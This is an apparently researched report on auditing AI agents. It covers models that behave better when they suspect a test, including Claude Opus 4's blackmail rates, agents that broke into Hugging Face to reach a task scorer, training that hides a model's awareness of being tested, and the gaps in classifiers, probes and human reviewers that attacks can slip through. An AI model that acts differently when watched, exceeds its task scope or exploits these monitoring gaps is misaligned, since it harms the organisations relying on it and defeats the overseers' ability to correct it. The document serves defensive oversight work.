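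### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask a model whether it is looking at a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. This shows how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but the model may not have considered the question while doing the original task.

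To detect evaluation awareness, researchers can have a second language model read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts and look for statements such as "this appears to be a test". *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo 3, a family of open models, where stated awareness changed little between the first two stages of later training, then rose substantially after reinforcement learning.

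A judge can find only the awareness that a model puts into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, published in a 2026 system card, that show how much a judge can miss. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests that the model mentioned without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would suggest that the newer model was less aware.

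The third method uses a *probe*, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six open-weight models they studied, the best probe separated an honesty test from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The probe scores also barely correlated with stated awareness on individual prompts, and in four of the six models a random direction in the activations did at least as well.

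### Better behaviour in suspected tests

In one version of the blackmail scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* study, Claude Opus 4 was told to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model said it was in a test 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4% of the time, and reached no conclusion in the rest. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

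The model chose these labels itself, so something else in its reasoning in a given run could have affected both the label and the decision to blackmail. Anthropic also warns that stated reasoning may not match the process that produced the action. Experiments that alter awareness directly give mixed results. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Schoen's team changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about tests. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that altering awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

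Feng and colleagues suppressed 5,000 neurons linked to statements about being tested in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The model then refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it would have said nothing about a test. The missing statements explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from the neurons' direct effect on refusal, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of awareness. It suggests that stopping a model from mentioning tests would do little to make it behave in tests more as it does in real use.

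An auditor can use Anthropic's split to estimate how much reassurance a clean run provides. Suppose an agent is either safe and never misbehaves, or dangerous and misbehaves at the rates Anthropic measured. A dangerous agent would behave well in 44.9% of the runs it classified as real, so one clean run cuts the odds that the agent is dangerous by 55%. It would behave well in 93.5% of the runs it classified as tests, so a clean run cuts the odds by only 6.5%. Since $0.935^{12}\approx 0.45$, about 12 clean runs that the agent classified as tests provide as much reassurance as one that it classified as real.

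A run in which the agent doesn't mention being tested may also need to count for less. Suppose a dangerous agent recognises tests as often as Opus 4.5 did when asked, mentions them as often as Opus 4.5 did, and never mentions one it hasn't recognised. It would then be aware of the test in only 1.7% of its silent runs, and a clean silent run would cut the odds of danger by 54%. With the figures for Opus 4.6, it would be aware in 44% of silent runs, and a clean one would cut the odds by only 34%. These numbers combine results from different models and tests, so they illustrate the size of the problem but shouldn't be used as actual weights.

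A contextual risk score that credits an agent for past good behaviour should give much less credit for sessions the agent thought were tests, including real work it mistook for a test. In an extreme case, the credit may be close to zero. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Harmful actions in suspected tests

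An agent may also take less care if it thinks its environment isn't real, because it then has less reason to avoid causing damage. The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic reviewed may be an example, since the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation. However, the investigation cannot show what the model would have done without that instruction.

Another agent may know that its actions have real effects but care more about its test score. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used AI agents to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Of these, 97 wanted access to, or information about, the automated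 scorer for their task. This was the main motive for about 60%, while roughly 30% mainly wanted task solutions or records of other agents' work.

The agents often acknowledged that the break-in was outside the scope of their task, but ethical concerns rarely limited what they did. Many also believed that the scorer would check how they had solved the task. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up such a check. In this case, knowing about the test did not make the agents behave better, and their false belief about the check gave them a reason to look for information about the scorer.

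METR did not inspect the classifications in detail. All 100 agents had joined the break-in, so the figures also can't show whether agents that do harm are more likely to take an interest in the scorer than agents that don't. They are still a reason for a monitor to record statements that a situation is fake separately from statements that a scorer will judge the result. An agent doing ordinary office work has little reason to investigate how someone will score it, so statements about a scorer deserve attention even if the agent never mentions a test.

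### Using the sign in a risk score

Evaluation awareness could make an agent's next action either safer or more dangerous, and an auditor often won't know which. Let $w$ be the probability that awareness makes harm more likely, by a factor of $k$, and suppose that otherwise it makes harm less likely by a factor of $d$. If the stakes stay the same, awareness multiplies the expected loss by

$$wk+\frac{1-w}{d}.$$

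Anthropic's split suggests a value of about 8.5 for $d$, but no experiment gives a comparable value for $k$. The expected loss would rise if $w$ were above 18% with $k = 5$, or above 47% with $k = 2$. An auditor who thinks the two effects are equally likely should therefore give the action somewhat higher priority in both cases, because carelessness can multiply the expected loss, while better behaviour can at most remove it.

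The adjustment should be small for low-stakes actions, since the calculation depends on a guess about $k$. It matters more when an agent on a live system says it is in a test and proposes something irreversible. The organisation knows the agent is wrong, so it has good reason to hold the action until a reviewer checks whether the agent understands what it would change.

The reviewer shouldn't treat an agent's statement that it is being tested as evidence of bad intent. Opus 4 said it was in a test in nearly two thirds of Anthropic's runs, and it was right. An agent that notices an implausible email or an invented company may just be reasoning well. The audit's outcome should depend on what the agent did or tried to do, and a harmless action should still count as a false alarm even if the agent suspected a test.

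### Models that voice suspicion routinely

Some models mention tests so often that auditing the runs where they do would use up much of the audit budget. Donnelly and colleagues measured how often Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, mentioned tests on different kinds of prompt. They kept separate counts of suspicions that someone was evaluating the model and remarks that a prompt looked like a test question.

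| Prompts | Suspected an evaluation | Noticed a test question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations (WildChat) | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Harmful tasks for agents (AgentHarm) | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Scenarios from *Agentic misalignment* | 13.5% | 4.5% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.0% | 34.5% |

The model suspected an evaluation more often in ordinary conversations than in the AgentHarm tests. Some of this suspicion was reasonable, because WildChat's anonymous users sometimes tried to get around the safeguards of the models they used. But an organisation's staff also test their agents with odd requests, which a monitor can't always distinguish from an outsider's attack.

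Suppose the 100,000 actions in the earlier example come from 500 sessions, and agents suspect an evaluation in 9.5% of harmless sessions. The sign would then appear in about 48 harmless sessions a day. Reading them all at 20 minutes each would take 16 hours, more than three times the single reviewer's five-hour budget. By the Bayes calculation used for goal conflict, a sign this common among harmless sessions could multiply the odds of harm by at most 10.5, and the true factor is probably much smaller.

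As with goal conflict, the sign is more useful for ranking actions that the monitor has already flagged. The organisation should also measure how often each model voices suspicion during harmless work, and measure again after every update. If an update raised the rate tenfold, as happened in the training run that Schoen and colleagues studied, a fixed rule would produce about ten times as many alerts even if the new version were no more dangerous.

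### How far stated reasoning can be relied on

Reading a model's reasoning is still one of the better ways to predict what it will do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some changed the model's situation and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to identify the model's steps or predict misconduct such as cheating on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

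Monitors did very poorly, however, on one evaluation of whether models were telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found no significant loss of monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs, but says much larger runs could have a different effect. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and a smaller model that did so could match a larger one's ability while being easier to monitor. This uses more computing, which an organisation short of reviewers might accept.

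A monitor can also ask follow-up questions after a suspicious action, when asking can no longer affect what the agent did. OpenAI's preliminary results show that this helps, mainly because the model reveals more in its reasoning about the question than in its reply. A monitor could use the same method to ask whether the agent had thought it was being tested, but the answer might reflect a suspicion that the agent formed only when asked.

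A model's reasoning can be useful to a monitor without accurately describing how the model reached its decision. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that researchers have to establish these two properties separately. Monitorability, which OpenAI defines as a monitor's ability to predict relevant facts about an agent's behaviour, matters more for a risk score. If an agent's statements about a test reliably came before careless actions, they would be useful even if they didn't cause the carelessness. Nobody has yet measured how reliably such statements predict careless actions in ordinary use.

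Training can also stop a model from saying that it is being tested without removing its awareness of the test. Donnelly and colleagues showed this by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it not to discuss tests or the symbol in its reasoning. When a prompt told the model that it belonged to this family, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers to the exam questions but mentioned noticing a test question in its reasoning only 17.0% of the time, half as often as before.

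A risk score could have the same effect by accident. If mentioning tests raised an agent's score, and the developer used the audit results in training, the agent could learn to stop mentioning them while behaving just as before. The organisation should therefore keep this part of the score out of training. As with stated plans to deceive, the absence of such remarks should barely lower the score.

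### Whether probes can fill the gap

Probes could in principle detect awareness that a model doesn't state. Donnelly and colleagues tested this using the symbol, which marked the prompts the model had apparently recognised as tests. They tried ten probes and two other ways of reading a model's internal activity, all built from the original model. None consistently did better than chance, even though the trained model relied on fairly obvious clues. But the model almost never added the symbol in the two sets of agent tasks, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about probes on agents.

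Heidari and colleagues got better results because their problem was easier. Their probes had to separate prompts from different sources, which they might have done using differences in style or subject. Predicting whether a model will recognise a particular prompt as a test is harder, because tests and ordinary requests can look alike.

Even the easier results would give a weak signal in an audit queue. Feng and colleagues' probe for QwQ-32B had an AUROC of 0.81. If its scores for tests and for ordinary text follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary text would detect only about 14% of tests. Under the same conditions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 would detect about 6%.

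Many organisations can't use a probe because their model supplier doesn't give customers access to the model's internal activations. Those that can run one should compare its scores with audit results before letting it affect which actions reviewers see. Until then, a clear statement in the agent's reasoning is a better reason than a probe score to look more closely.

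## Tests of contextual risk scores on AI agents' tool calls

Most risk scores for agents' actions use facts such as which tool the agent is calling, what the user asked for, and what the agent has already read and done. They ignore what the agent believes, which is harder for software to check. In 2026, several teams tested such scores on tool calls, the structured requests an agent makes to run a command, change a file or send a message.

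### Ranking calls for review

STARS, which Zhang and colleagues released in April 2026, scores tool calls so reviewers can rank them when there is time to review only some. It separates *capability risk*, the harm a tool could do in general, from *activation risk*, the danger of a particular call given the user's request and the events before it.

The capability score depends on the tool's permissions, warning signs in its description, and how trustworthy its source is. The activation score uses five signals:

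- risky or destructive intent in the user's request
- sensitive content in the call, such as data that would leave the organisation
- untrusted sources among the outputs the agent has read
- risk that has built up over earlier steps
- data from an untrusted source flowing into code, a file or an outgoing message

The request's intent and the call's content form a base score $b$. The three signals about earlier events form a context score $c$. With the default settings,

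$$\text{activation}=b+0.25\,g\,c,$$

where $g$ is larger when the tool fits the request. STARS then rescales the capability and activation scores so that most calls fall between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on capability.

Suppose a tool that runs commands has the maximum capability score, 0.40, and an agent uses it to list files, with a base score of 0.05. The combined score is 0.62 if nothing in the context is suspicious. If the agent has just read planted instructions, so that $c$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 1, the combined score is 0.93. A weaker tool with a capability score of 0.15 would get 0.47 in the same suspicious context and rank below the routine file listing. As with AURA's weighted average, a high value on one factor can outweigh a low value on another.

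Zhang and colleagues built a set of 3,000 calls by rewriting seed cases with templates and a language model. They used 2,100 for training and tuning and split the rest into two test sets of 450. The first had the same mixture of harmless requests and attacks as the training data. The second came from planted-instruction attacks, which the training data left out. Each method ranked the calls in both test sets, and the researchers measured what share of the top 45 were high-risk.

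| Ranking method | Familiar mixture | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 16.9% | 36.4% |
| Capability only | 20.6% | 8.3% |
| Agent Audit, an open-source scanner | 15.2% | 41.6% |
| Activation without context | 11.1% | 40.0% |
| Activation with context | 17.8% | 53.3% |
| Capability and activation combined | 20.0% | 55.6% |

In the planted-instruction test, the combined score put 25 high-risk calls in the top 45, compared with about 16 for a random order. Most of the improvement came from context. Ranking by capability alone did much worse than chance, perhaps because the planted instructions often misused tools that look fairly harmless. In the familiar mixture, no method clearly beat a random order. The combined score found nine high-risk calls, when seven or eight would be expected by chance.

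These are small numbers, and the 450 planted-instruction calls are variants of only 102 source cases. High-risk calls were also thousands of times more common in the test than in an organisation where one action in 100,000 is harmful. The test is reasonable evidence that context improves the ranking when the danger depends on what an agent has read, but we can't use it to predict how many real attacks would reach the top of an audit queue.

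Neither activation with context nor the combined score is calibrated well enough to use as suspicion in an expected-loss calculation. On the familiar mixture, predicted risk differed from target risk by an average of 0.22 for activation with context and 0.28 for the combined score.

The choice of thresholds matters as much as the ranking. Zhang and colleagues compared two settings that ranked calls identically. On the familiar mixture, one caught only 2.5% of malicious calls but blocked no harmless ones, while the other caught 23.8% of malicious calls and blocked 15.3% of harmless ones.

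### Adding up risk during a task

STARS uses an agent's earlier steps to score its next call. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, set limits on a whole task instead. Their system, which they developed at the AI search company Perplexity with two universities, works in three steps:

1. Before the task starts, a language model extracts any limits in the user's request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails.
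2. The model matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. Each category has a list of permitted tools and limits on three running totals: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. The limits are the 95th percentiles of past harmless runs.
3. During the task, fixed rules check every call. They block a call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a running total, the agent has to reconsider, and that limit then rises by half.

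If new work resembles past work, about 5% of harmless tasks will exceed each running total, so between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one. An organisation with 500 sessions a day that reviewed all of these would read 25 to 75, which would take at least eight hours at 20 minutes each. Using the 99th percentile, an option Du and colleagues mention, would reduce the number to between 5 and 15, which one reviewer could read in at most five hours.

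The main experiments measured how often planted instructions succeeded in hijacking an agent, and how often the agent still completed the user's task.

| Test set | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
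| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

None of the 13 other defences had both fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks than RATION on any of the four test sets. Some were safer but much less useful. On DTap, for example, one let only 11.2% of attacks succeed, but agents using it completed 27.3% of their tasks.

Most of the protection came from the user's own limits. In the telecoms part of DTap, these limits cut the attack success rate from 42.3% to 14.7%. The list of permitted tools reduced it further, to 6.4%, and the running totals made no difference. On AgentDyn, the running totals cut the attack success rate from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. The totals count calls, not expected losses, so one large transfer adds no more to them than one small edit.

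The running totals may work better against an overeager agent than against a hijacked one. In 12 tasks, the web page the user had named was missing. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in ten of the runs, often by searching well beyond the user's request. The best of six other defences reduced this to three runs, and RATION reduced it to none. With so few runs, the true rate of unsafe runs under RATION could still be as high as 22%.

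RATION also needs benign past runs that resemble new work. In the main tests, these runs came from the same test sets as the new tasks, so they probably matched them more closely than an organisation's old logs would. When Du and colleagues used runs from invented tasks instead, the attack success rate changed by less than one percentage point, but RATION obstructed more legitimate work. On ASB, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 80% to 48%.

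### How auto mode checks an action

By November 2026, Anthropic's auto mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
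2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and either clears the action or blocks it.
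5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach.

The process starts with a rough judgement of the stakes, so the classifier doesn't spend time on actions that are harmless or easy to reverse. The system reserves the slower check, a kind of automated audit, for the actions that look most suspicious.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Stage | Harmless actions flagged (10,000 real actions) | Harmful actions missed (52 real cases) | Harmful actions missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
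|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the harmful actions that the filter had caught. In the hypothetical organisation with 100,000 actions a day, the filter alone would produce about 8,500 false alarms. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 425 hours, compared with 20 hours for the 400 that remain after the slower check.

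In that organisation, the two stages would miss 0.17 harmful actions a day. The slower check clears 0.10 of these, and the filter never flags the other 0.07. About 60% of missed harmful actions are therefore among the 8,100 or so actions a day that the filter flags and the slower check clears, although these are only 8% of all actions that get past both stages. A reviewer who checked 20 of them at random each day would find a harmful one about every 11 years, compared with every 80 years when choosing from all actions that get past both stages. Neither rate is useful for catching attacks, but the difference is a reason to take more of the random audits from actions on which the two stages disagree.

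The 52 real cases are a weak basis for such calculations. They came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. All 52 involved overeager agents, and the miss rate could be very different for an agent trying to hide its actions.

### Consent and the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which could contain planted instructions.

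The classifier was also more accurate on the tests of overeager behaviour when Anthropic left out the explanations and tool results. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the decision. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't always identify where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

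In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In terms of a contextual risk score, the classifier got the stakes right but underestimated the chance that the action was unauthorised.

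Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. One alternative is to require users to explicitly approve the exact target of each irreversible action. This would replace a judgement about consent with a record that software can check. Users would have to answer more questions, so the rule would work best for a short list of high-stakes actions.

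### Giving the classifier more context

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of those that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command might discard unsaved work.

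The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw. On the separate set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the added context also helps with unfamiliar attacks. But Anthropic didn't report how the change affected false alarms, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgement rather than from blocking more actions. Anthropic also warns that the attacks were synthetic and more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

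More information about a command's actual effects could also help. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. A settings file in each project determines what the command deletes, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another. The command's text is identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the text can't tell them apart.

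The Caper system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. It then produces a short report of the files that changed, the protected files the command read and the connections it attempted. A language model compares this report with the user's request, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On 682 coding tasks, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems, including auto mode.

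A second test paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a safe one that used the same request and command. Caper allowed harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only one of the safe ones. Monitors that relied on text tended to block both tasks in a pair. Giving the monitor a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while giving it the observed effects reduced both.

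Wu and colleagues tested their own system and ran each task only once. They also ran auto mode with a classifier model from OpenAI instead of Anthropic's own, so the comparison is weak evidence about the version that customers use. The method is limited to actions whose effects software can undo, so a bank couldn't use it to try out a payment and then reverse it.

### Independent tests of auto mode

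Outside researchers found much higher error rates on a harder kind of task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests to manage software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but did not specify exactly what the agent could change, how far it could go or how risky the work was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

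Part of the problem was that auto mode doesn't check file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. But the classifier also did no better than random blocking on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The result is consistent with Anthropic's finding that most misses come from misjudging consent, because the requests were designed to make consent hard to judge. It also predates the August changes. An organisation whose staff write vague requests should still expect a catch rate well below 83%. Such an organisation could also treat some project files, such as those that control live systems, as high-stakes and have edits to them checked.

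Trajectory Labs ran another outside test, this one commissioned by Anthropic. It tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode. The classifier therefore had almost nothing to stop, so the test is much better evidence about the models than about the classifier.

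### When context helps most

Every test so far compared scores on a fixed set of cases. But a reviewer also learns from each audit, and past results may eventually predict harm better than context does. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) studied this in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, using 824 recorded trials of an airline customer-service agent across 70 scenarios. They aimed to find as many serious failures as possible with a limited number of trials.

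Each scenario $i$ has an impact score $I_i$, from 1 for a lookup to 5 for an irreversible action. The method uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario, draws one value $\tilde\theta_i$ at random from that range, and runs the scenario with the highest $I_i\tilde\theta_i$. Scenarios with few trials have wide ranges, so they sometimes get a high draw and are run again.

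The contextual version also predicts each scenario's failure rate from facts known in advance, such as whether it involves a payment. It gives this prediction the weight of two trials, so context has less influence as results accumulate. If the prediction is 70%, the estimated failure rate before any trials is 60%, compared with 50% without context. After one failure in ten trials, the estimates are 24% with context and 17% without.

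The table shows the failures found, weighted by impact, as a percentage of the maximum possible with the same number of trials.

| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal trials for every scenario | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% |
| Observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% |
| Observed failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| Thompson sampling without context | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% |
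| Thompson sampling with context | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% |

Context made a statistically clear difference only at 50 and 100 trials. Even at 50 trials, it added just four percentage points to a method that already used impact and past results. Multiplying the observed failure rate by impact did almost as well and is much simpler.

An audit team sees so few harmful actions that it is always short of results. This could make context useful for longer, but the contextual method also has to learn from failures. Judging by the paper's cost figures, about two in five randomly chosen trials failed, so 50 trials gave it plenty of examples. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, a team could audit thousands of actions without finding a harmful one. It would then have to rely on expert judgement or synthetic attacks to decide which context matters.

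The scenarios also couldn't react to being tested. At 50 trials, the contextual method spent only 2.8% of its budget on scenarios that never failed, compared with 34.2% when every scenario got equal trials. This saves effort when failures are accidental, but an adaptive attacker could switch to types of action with no recorded failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury likewise warn that a scenario with few trials hasn't been shown to be safe. A team using their method for audits should set a minimum audit rate for every type of action.

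### Attackers who know the score

Few of these tests let an attacker respond to the score. When Du and colleagues tested RATION against attackers who knew how it worked and could learn from repeated attempts, the attackers' success rate in the telecoms tests rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%, though an extra safeguard reduced it to 1.2%. The researchers used the same attacks on other defences without tailoring the attacks to each one, so the results can't show which defence would best resist an attacker who adapts to it.

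Apollo deliberately searched for weaknesses in auto mode, so its attacks are more informative than randomly generated examples. But the drop from 12% to 7% comes from testing the old and new classifiers on the same attacks. Attackers who could study the new version might find other weaknesses, so a better test would let them attack again after every change.

An organisation should also measure how often an attacker succeeds over several attempts, because an agent can usually try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past auto mode, and three refusals in a row returned control to a person, an agent that kept trying would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts would probably resemble one another, so the true figure may be lower. An organisation can reduce it by raising an agent's risk score after each refusal and, for high-stakes actions, calling a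 reviewer after the first refusal.

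## What human reviewers catch

Sending an action to a reviewer prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises the danger. In a large experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, most people did not recognise it, although reviewers were assumed to do so in most of the examples so far.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. In an environment built for it, they worked with Anthropic's coding agent and approved or refused its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

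The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

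Willison pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Testers refused only 5% of these, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The 13.6% is probably lower than a trained auditor would achieve. The testers didn't know the environment well, which made it harder to judge what a command might destroy, and they had nothing of their own to lose. Approving a destructive command in a disposable test environment may even be reasonable. They were also trying to finish a coding task, whereas an auditor only has to review.

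The comparison may also overstate how well the classifier performs. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it chose clearly dangerous commands. The classifier did far worse when Ji and colleagues gave it vague requests. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment. It also doesn't explain how the vendor timed the swap, so part of the fall from 17% to 5% could be due to differences between testers. For example, people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

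Even so, an auditor would have to do much better than the testers for the scheme to work. In the hypothetical organisation with one harmful action a day, the monitor flags 83% of harmful actions. If reviewers read every flag but recognised only 13.6% of the harmful actions among them, they would catch one about every nine days. At that rate, checking every high-privilege action in the audit game would lower the attacker's expected gain per action only from 100 to 86.

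### Records of ordinary use

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts (an earlier article gave 93%). This doesn't prove they are careless, because if one action in 100,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.999% of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They probably reject many of these because they want the work done differently, not because the plan is dangerous. Even so, the higher rejection rate suggests that people pay more attention to a proposal they can understand as a whole than to a single command.

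Many users avoid permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effects clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Organisations should therefore be wary of treating every user-approved action as benign data.

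Anthropic also compared harm in real manual-approval and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

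These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all ten. If they also flagged 150 harmless sessions with manual approval and 400 in auto mode, perhaps because blocked commands look suspicious, the seriously harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The gap would match Anthropic's even though both modes were equally safe.

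Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have done different work. If the grading model tends to miss the same harms as the classifier, it will undercount harm in auto mode. A random sample of sessions from each mode, with people checking some of the grades, would be better evidence, though it would have to be very large to include enough serious harm.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a wider range of agents. Researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API and had Claude classify them. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than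 in the simplest (87%).

If 0.8% of actions were irreversible, the hypothetical organisation would have 800 of them a day. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take 40 hours, eight times what its one reviewer has. So even if the organisation reviewed only irreversible actions, it would still need to rank them by expected loss.

The same research found that people change how they supervise the coding agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, found that those who watched an agent's output and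 interrupted it when necessary reviewed approval requests less closely. Only 20% of developers in the study logged or audited the agent's actions. A person who is watching can stop a mistake that develops over several minutes, but can rarely stop a deletion that takes a second.

### Why people miss rare cases

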